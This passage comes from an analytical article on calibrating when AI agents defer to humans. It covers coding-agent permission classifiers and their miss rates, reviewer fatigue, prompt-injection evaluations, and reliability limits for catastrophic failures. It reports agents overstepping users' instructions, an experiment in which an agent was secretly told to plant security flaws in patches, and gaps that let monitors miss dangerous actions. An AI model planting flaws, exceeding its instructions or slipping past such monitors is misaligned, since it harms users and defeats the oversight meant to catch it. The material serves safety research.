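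| 15% | 71.4% | 45% | $0.30 |
| 10% | 76.6% | 62% | $0.41 |
| 5% | 80.6% | 79% | $0.52 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

The system stayed within every budget, but choosing the model at random was almost as accurate at the same cost. Random choice was 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate for budgets from 5% to 20%, and 1.1 points more accurate for the 25% budget.

The shortlist caused part of the problem. When the guardian could choose from all the answers, accuracy at the 25% budget rose from 62.1% to 68.7%, with the same handovers and about 10% higher costs. An agent that asks a person to choose from its own top-ranked options could have the same weakness.

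A better primary model helped more. GPT-4.1 mini was right 77.4% of the time alone. With a 2.5% budget, the system matched the guardian's accuracy while handing over 41% of questions. (Overman and Bayati say this took 40% of the guardian's cost, but their prices imply 61%.)

They also tested the trade-off between helpfulness and safety on 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. The primary model rated only helpfulness. Alone, it picked the more helpful reply 51.9% of the time, with an average excess severity of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3. With a budget of 0.3, average excess severity fell to 0.25 and the share of more helpful picks fell to 32.5%, with the guardian deciding 72% of cases. Random mixing at the same severity would have picked the more helpful reply about 29% of the time. The guardian in this test was a rule that read the human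 severity labels, so it never misjudged which reply was less severe, and a real guardian would do worse.

Overman and Bayati also state a theorem that no other rule based on the same score gap can be much more useful within the budget, and that their rule's shortfall shrinks like 1/n. The printed proof applies a bound on the average risk over calibration sets to each set separately. Without a stronger smoothness assumption, sampling noise can cause a much larger shortfall, of order 1/√n.

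### What deployed coding agents show

Coding agents are now the largest test of these trade-offs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow each action instead of the user. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, it stops and defers to the user.

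Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, using the first stage alone instead of both would block about 780 more harmless actions for every extra dangerous one it stopped.

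The estimate of usefulness is much more precise than the estimate of safety. With 10,000 harmless actions, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 28%.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most actions inside a restricted environment and needs approval to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether to give this approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed a review, and each of these would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

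An independent test produced much worse figures for Claude Code. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling some old jobs without being told exactly which ones.

| System and test | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only (Anthropic) | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both stages (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 17% |
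| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Codex, real requests and synthetic dangers (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% | 9.7% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because their tasks put permitted and forbidden targets close together. The same gate can therefore have a miss rate of 17% or 81%, depending on the tasks. Codex's 9.7% miss rate is for synthetic cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted. Its miss rate was 0.7% on synthetic prompt injections, which contain outside text meant to hijack the agent.

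None of these figures comes with a statistical guarantee. Neither company reports a threshold calibrated to a risk budget, and Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat the review as a guarantee of security. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% would require a test with at least 59 dangerous actions, all of them blocked, and the result would apply only to similar work.

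A perfect score on a small test doesn't provide a strong guarantee either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of prompt injection, including attacks on agents that use a browser. The evaluation made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If repeated attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the results are closer to 72 independent trials, which support only an upper limit of about 4% on the share of such scenarios in which an attack would succeed. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models without it.

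### When more requests mean less attention

Manual approval may be a weak standard of comparison. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early in the session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. The gap is still too large to ignore, although the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic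 has an interest in the result.

By November 2026, auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

If the reviewer pays less attention as requests increase, the reviewer's error rate depends on the threshold. Suppose the reviewer in the four-band example catches 90% of wrong actions when there are 50 to check, but only 15% when there are 1,000. These rates are invented for illustration.

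| Bands deferred | Actions to check | Errors the agent makes | Share of the rest caught | Errors the reviewer misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 41 | 90% | 2.5 | 43.5 |
| C, D | 150 | 21 | 70% | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| B, C, D | 400 | 6 | 40% | 36 | 42 |
| A, B, C, D | 1,000 | 0 | 15% | 56 | 56 |

The usual formula counts deferred actions as safe, so it rates each stricter threshold as an improvement. When the reviewer's misses are included, deferring more than C and D makes the system less safe. An owner who lowers the threshold after an incident could therefore cause more incidents.

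Reviewer fatigue also undermines the calibration. Conformal risk control requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case. But if the agent also defers band B, a tired reviewer may approve a bad action in band D that they would otherwise have caught. Reviews made under a light workload don't show how people would perform under a heavier one, so the owner has to test each candidate threshold with reviewers who get as many requests as that threshold would send them. The owner could measure the catch rate as Anthropic did, by mixing in requests that look dangerous but do nothing if approved.

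Fewer, larger decisions might hold people's attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of that difference must come from plans offering more to disagree with, but it shows users are willing to say no.

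## Whether any threshold can keep out catastrophic failures, 1993 to 2026

Choosing an operating point means deciding how many errors to accept. Accepting some errors is reasonable for failed searches or misfiled emails, but not for catastrophic failures, which are so severe or irreversible that even one is unacceptable. For example, an agent might delete a company's only backup or publish its customers' medical records. A threshold might well prevent such events, but it is difficult to show in advance that it will.

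### A small rate times a large number

An agent that takes a million actions under a risk budget of 0.1% can make 1,000 errors without exceeding it. Any of them could be catastrophic, because a plain error rate counts all errors equally.

A separate limit on the risk of catastrophe per action would have to shrink as the agent takes more actions. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a risk of about one in 20 million per action.

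*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

A code-editing test by Overman and Bayati shows that a system with a low risk target can still let security flaws through. In about half of 300 tasks, they secretly told an agent to plant a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Their system for calibrating caution, with a 1% target, solved 39 tasks but deployed about four flawed patches. Always choosing the least thorough patch, which never contained a planted flaw, solved 36 tasks, so the system's three extra solved tasks would be a poor trade if one flaw could ruin the company.

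### How much failure-free testing is enough

Certifying with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million failure-free test cases, by the binomial formula. Certifying with the same confidence that an agent's next million actions have at most a 5% chance of including a catastrophe takes about 58 million failure-free cases, or 58 for each action.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly establish how reliable systems such as flight controls are. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

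Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether records from debugging could shorten the test. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

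They also calculate what someone with no prior opinion about a system should conclude from a perfect record. After t_0 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t_0 / (t_0 + t).

If this result is applied to actions instead of hours, a million actions without a failure give only a 50% chance of getting through the next million without one, and a 9% chance of getting through the next ten million. Someone who starts with a strong belief that the system is safe can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the belief and not from the test.

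AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each test took a minute, 1,000 copies could run 58 million cases in about 40 days. Butler and Finelli allowed for a similar exception. A system that receives one input a month but takes 0.1 seconds to test on each input could reach their target in 16 days of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they warned that doubts about the test itself then become more important, such as whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the situation that leads to a catastrophe, more runs in that simulator can't remove that doubt. They also said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on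 what can be demonstrated, because that limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Adding a second safeguard usually helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action once in a million. But if 1% of dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and each monitor independently misses a tenth of these and none of the others, both miss one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in software, where programs written by teams working independently still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

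### Relaxing after a quiet period

Adaptive thresholds don't require millions of test cases before deployment, but they tighten only after a failure. Undoing the tightening from one failure takes 19 failure-free steps at a 5% target and 999,999 at a target of one in a million. The lower target makes the threshold relax more slowly, but it still relaxes until a failure occurs or the agent no longer defers. If the first failure is irreversible, tightening the threshold afterward is too late to prevent the harm.

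A target of zero would stop the relaxation. With the settings from the earlier email example, Overman and Bayati's bound would then allow 11 failures in total. A larger step size reduces the number, but the system still can't learn that it is too permissive until a failure occurs. If the agent starts out so cautious that it always chooses the baseline, it avoids failures as long as the baseline is safe, but with a target of zero it then never does anything else.

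Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events" and say it complements monitoring individual actions. Methods that certify a looser threshold before using it don't relax the threshold just because nothing has gone wrong recently. But when failures are very rare, certification again takes millions of cases.

### Weighting failures by severity

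One improvement is to assign catastrophes a much larger loss than ordinary errors. Conformal risk control allows this, but the number of calibration cases it needs grows with the largest possible loss, B. It needs at least about B/alpha cases, even if none of them has a loss.

Suppose an ordinary error counts as 1, a catastrophe counts as 10,000, and the budget is an average loss of 0.05 per action. The developer needs at least about 200,000 calibration cases. If the agent accepts bands A and B in the four-band example, ordinary errors use 0.021 of the 0.05, which raises the minimum to about 345,000. Accepting C as well raises it to about 1.1 million. These figures assume no catastrophe occurs during calibration.

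With these weights, the budget limits the chance of a catastrophe to five in a million per action. Certifying that limit directly with conformal risk control would also take about 200,000 cases. Weighting makes the budget reflect what the owner cares about, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed.

The guarantee also requires someone to set a maximum loss, B. If the loss has no limit, B is infinite and the agent has to defer everything. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) lets the largest possible loss depend on how boldly the system acts, which can tighten the bound. Limiting the damage itself would help for the same reason. If a spending limit cut the worst loss from 10,000 to 100, the minimum number of cases would fall from 200,000 to 2,000.

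### Limiting the average of the worst cases

Banks and energy companies often measure risk by the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. This is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. *Conformal Risk Control* left open whether its method could limit CVaR, and Yeh and colleagues showed that it can. They choose a cut-off t without using the calibration data and replace each loss L with

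t + max(L − t, 0)/q,

where q is the share of cases in the tail. They then apply conformal risk control to these adjusted losses.

With a tail of 1%, each unit of loss above the cut-off t counts 100 times, including the loss assumed for the unseen case. If t is 0 and the calibration set has no losses, the minimum number of cases is about B/(q × alpha). For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.1, that is about 1,000 cases, compared with about ten for the same limit on the average loss.

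If every failure has a loss of 1, the method adds nothing to an ordinary error limit. An average loss (CVaR) of 0.1 in the worst 1% of cases means that 0.1% of all cases fail. CVaR is more informative when failures differ in size, but a one-in-a-million catastrophe makes up only one ten-thousandth of the worst 1%. Narrowing the tail to the worst millionth would raise the minimum number of cases from 1,000 to ten million.

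*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to harmful text. For each prompt, a language model writes several responses, and the system keeps those with an automatic toxicity score below a threshold. People rate the responses in the calibration set, so the threshold can correct for differences between the automatic score and human judgement.

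Chen and colleagues' main guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of rated prompts grows, and its safety margin depends on how much the observed ratings vary. If 1,000 prompts produce no catastrophic response, neither the estimated tail average nor the margin reflects the possibility of one. They also consider bounds that hold for finite samples, but these are more conservative.

### Failures that past decisions hide

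Even a very large calibration set can lack the cases that matter. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies records in which earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observed. For instance, a bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan.

In one of Mansouri's examples, the outcomes of a quarter of all cases are known, and half of those are bad. One model always predicts a good outcome and another always predicts a bad one, so each is wrong on half the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. If they are all bad, the two figures swap. The records are identical either way, so collecting more of the same kind can't show which model is better.

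A deference threshold can create the same gap, because nobody finds out what a rejected action would have done. A calibration set of executed actions therefore contains few of the cases that a looser threshold would let through.

Mansouri calculates the range of possible tail risks under an assumed limit on how much hidden and known cases can differ. For example, suppose half of the known cases of some kind turn out badly, and the odds of a bad outcome are between half and twice as high in hidden cases of that kind. Then between a third and two thirds of the hidden cases turn out badly. In a simulation with losses from 0 to 1, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the width of the certified range from 0.61 to 0.15. Even with unlimited data, the width would have been 0.095.

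The missing cases can also change which model looks safest. Of 390,644 recorded loan applications from 2012, only 53,367 had known repayment outcomes. Among three models compared on those loans, the one trained to give defaults extra weight had the lowest average loss in the worst 5% of cases. When Mansouri estimated the risk for all applicants, that model had the highest risk. The estimate is uncertain because it extends to 180,903 applicants with low credit scores, none of whom received a loan.

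Recovering some of the hidden outcomes helps, especially if the developer picks those that contribute most to the uncertainty. Mansouri tested this on loans with known outcomes by hiding some of the outcomes and then revealing about 16% of the hidden ones. Choosing those that contributed most removed 61% of the uncertainty in the median test, compared with 16% for a random choice.

That works when an outcome exists but is missing from the records. A blocked action has no outcome to recover, so the developer has to rely on a reviewer's opinion or try the action in a sandbox. The assumed limit on how much the odds of failure differ between known and hidden cases also offers little protection against unprecedented failures. If known cases of some kind have a true failure rate of zero, even a limit that allows a thousandfold difference in odds implies that hidden cases of that kind never fail.

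### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures before any occur. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that it refuses once might produce dangerous instructions on another attempt. They measured the probability of a bad output for each test prompt, studied how quickly the highest probabilities rose as the number of prompts grew, and extrapolated the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

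In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability of a bad output by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-10^8 chance of a bad output and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have about a one-in-2,400 chance.

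The forecasts were useful over the range the researchers could check. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

The method relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail instead of observed failures. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three shapes that extreme-value theory allows and fit it to the ten highest scores. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, far short of the billions of queries that deployed models receive each day.

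They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, and no test prompt resembles that phrase, the ten highest scores will not reveal the danger. A forecast of trouble is still a valuable warning, but a reassuring forecast is much weaker evidence.

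### Predicting harm from theories

A person who understands what a backup is for can know that deleting the only one is dangerous without having seen it happen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard based on this kind of knowledge. The safeguard assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, updates those probabilities as observations arrive, and uses each theory to predict whether an action would cause harm.

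Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.01% |
| Second | 25% | 0.1% |
| Third | 5% | 20% |

The average prediction is about 1%, so a safeguard with a 5% limit on that average would allow the action. But if the third theory is right, the real risk is 20%. The cautious version therefore uses the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

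The method counts a theory as plausible if it has at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. The third theory has 5% of that combined probability, so it is included if c is 1% but not if c is 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if c is less than delta times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays in the plausible set at every moment with probability at least 1 − delta. When it does, the highest prediction in the set is never below the true risk, even if the data are not i.i.d.

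The guarantee can hold without any past catastrophes, but only if the true theory was among the candidates from the start, with a probability above zero. The developer also needs a rough idea of that probability to choose c. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and delta is 5%, c has to be below one in 20 million. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out could then block an action.

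A small experiment shows the resulting trade-off. An agent chose among ten options with random rewards, and a reward that was too high caused an "explosion" that ended the game. The system considered 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start, so a delta of 5% requires c to be below about 0.005%. The safeguard rejected almost every action when c was close to zero. When c was close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of exploding. Intermediate values of c did about as well as the plain average.

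The method would also be hard to use in a real agent. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to calculate the probabilities efficiently and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in an imperfect risk estimator.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use similar reasoning to choose the agent's whole plan. Their agent considers the most probable models of the world that together cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. If a human mentor might do substantially better, it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action.

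"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. This covers any event in a broad class, even if the designers don't know how to describe it. The mentor to whom the agent defers can still cause such an event, and the theorem doesn't stop the agent from repeating it afterwards. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance of deferring falls to zero.

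Here too, the true model must be among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by including every model a computer could in principle simulate, but the calculations then become intractable.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Most theories of learning let an agent make mistakes as long as its average performance improves. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this makes no sense if a single mistake can be catastrophic. An agent with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each of 10,000 steps has 100 expected catastrophes. With a 0.1% chance on each of a million steps, its average performance is ten times better, but the expected number of catastrophes rises to 1,000.

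Their agent instead tries to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. It can ask a mentor what to do, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The agent never observes how risky its own actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their first result is negative. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it completely. This holds even though they assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations. More precisely, copying what the mentor would do in situation x′ when the real situation is x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

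L × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant L.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class of rules simple enough to learn. As the number of steps grows, the agent's *total* extra risk compared with the mentor then approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor. An ordinary learning guarantee would only ensure that the average extra risk per step approaches zero.

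*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work with an algorithm that is a kind of deference rule. The agent asks the mentor for help if the underlying learning method requires an answer, or if the agent has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a sufficiently close past case. The second condition is a threshold on distance, so it needs examples of the mentor's actions but not of failures.

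This seems the most natural way to set a threshold for irreversible actions, but it depends heavily on how distance is measured, since similar commands can have very different effects. Plaut and colleagues require only that a suitable way of representing situations exists, and their algorithm doesn't need to know L, but someone has to supply the distances for a real agent. The agent also becomes only about as safe as its mentor, who may approve a dangerous action by mistake.

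### Fixed prohibitions with a threshold for the rest

The simplest alternative is to block certain actions whatever their score. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's million actions could destroy data or move large sums of money. A permission system could block those 1,000 unless a person approves them, and a calibrated threshold could handle the other 999,000. People can examine 1,000 actions carefully, but not a million. The risk budget then mainly covers errors the owner can tolerate, and an average is a sensible measure of those.

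Instead of relying on failure data, this approach assumes that the designers can list the dangerous actions in advance and that the system will recognise them. Cohen and Hutter consider it infeasible to define all bad outcomes in a complex environment. A ban on delete commands, for example, doesn't stop a script that overwrites the same files. Removing the agent's access to a backup is more reliable than recognising every command that could damage it.

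A short permission rule may also be simple enough for someone to check completely, which is an advantage over a learned risk score. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. They call the probability that it has no faults the probability of perfection. Careful design and proof provide the second kind of evidence, so they can support confidence in a simple rule without millions of test cases. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that such evidence could help with systems that combine two different safeguards, one of which might be perfect.

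Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. For example, a proof that an agent can never change the folder named "backup" won't help if the company's only usable copy is somewhere else.
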